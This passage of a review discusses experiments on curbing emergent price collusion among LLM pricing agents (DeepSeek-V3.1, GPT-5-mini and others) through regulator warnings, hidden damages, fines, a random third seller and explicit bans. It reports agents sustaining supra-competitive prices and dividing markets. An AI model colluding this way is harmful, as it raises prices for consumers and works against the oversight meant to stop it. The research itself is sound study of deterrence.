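Monitoring and fines lowered the average grade in all six pairings. Like Kaplow's fines, they are meant to make collusion cost a firm more than the firm gains from it.

The result is strong evidence about market division but weaker evidence about prices. The grade depends on how much firms specialise and how much one firm dominates each product, and the enforcer punished those same patterns. Two firms that both cut their output of both products would raise prices and could still get a grade of 0. Total profit was 16 percent lower than without rules, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines. Deterrence was far from complete, since the enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

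Such an enforcer needs to see everything and act fast. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and a marketplace operator could act that quickly but a court could not.

### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the standard two-firm pricing market with the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. Each combination of prompt and remedy had seven runs of 300 periods. These are the average prices over the last 50:

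| Remedy | First prompt | Second prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 |

The warning to agents was that a regulator was monitoring the market and might step in or impose penalties if prices stayed too high. Under the first prompt, the warning cut the overcharge by more than half. The second prompt produced no overcharge even without the warning.

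The damages scheme took money from the agents without explanation. It calculated the deduction by multiplying a firm's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection that grew while prices stayed high. At the monopoly price, it would eventually take about 16 of a firm's 34 units of profit per period, leaving about 18, less than the 22 the firm would earn under competition. The agents' plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, but their prices fell almost to the competitive level. Garra concludes that changing incentives works better than warning. The averages support this, but each condition had only seven runs.

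The scheme uses the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate from costs and demand. The regulator would penalise firms for cost increases it had missed.

The third seller had the largest effect, although it only picked random prices close to 1.473 and did not try to undercut anyone. Part of that effect comes from the added competition of one more seller, which is why the competitive price in the last row is lower. But both agents charged less than that price too. The random changes may also have kept them from settling on a high price, much as GPT-5 nano did in Lee's markets. GPT-5 nano's own prices mostly drifted far too high, though, so unpredictability alone is not a remedy. A government that copied the idea would also need a seller with real goods.

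### Why a ban worked in one study and failed in another

When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a plain instruction to avoid collusion, its prices fell almost to cost. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the ban made the same model's average grade worse, from 2.93 to 3.60. The choice of model therefore can't explain why the two results differ.

The type of market might matter, because an agent that chooses quantities has no obvious way to show that it isn't colluding. The grading also counts specialisation as market division once it goes too far. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues that the study set out to replicate, a firm's costs were 40 for one product and 50 for the other, with its rival's costs reversed. Two competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. An agent that dropped the second product would look like a cartel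 member, even if it had only taken the ban as advice to specialise.

The wording also differed. Garra's warning gives an agent a reason to avoid conspicuous prices, but it does not forbid anything or give the agent a reason to compete. Its effect fell between those of the two bans.

The CMA suggests that firms consider putting explicit anti-collusion constraints into the prompts of language-model pricing tools. That costs almost nothing and may work, but a firm would have to test it with its own agent in its own market.
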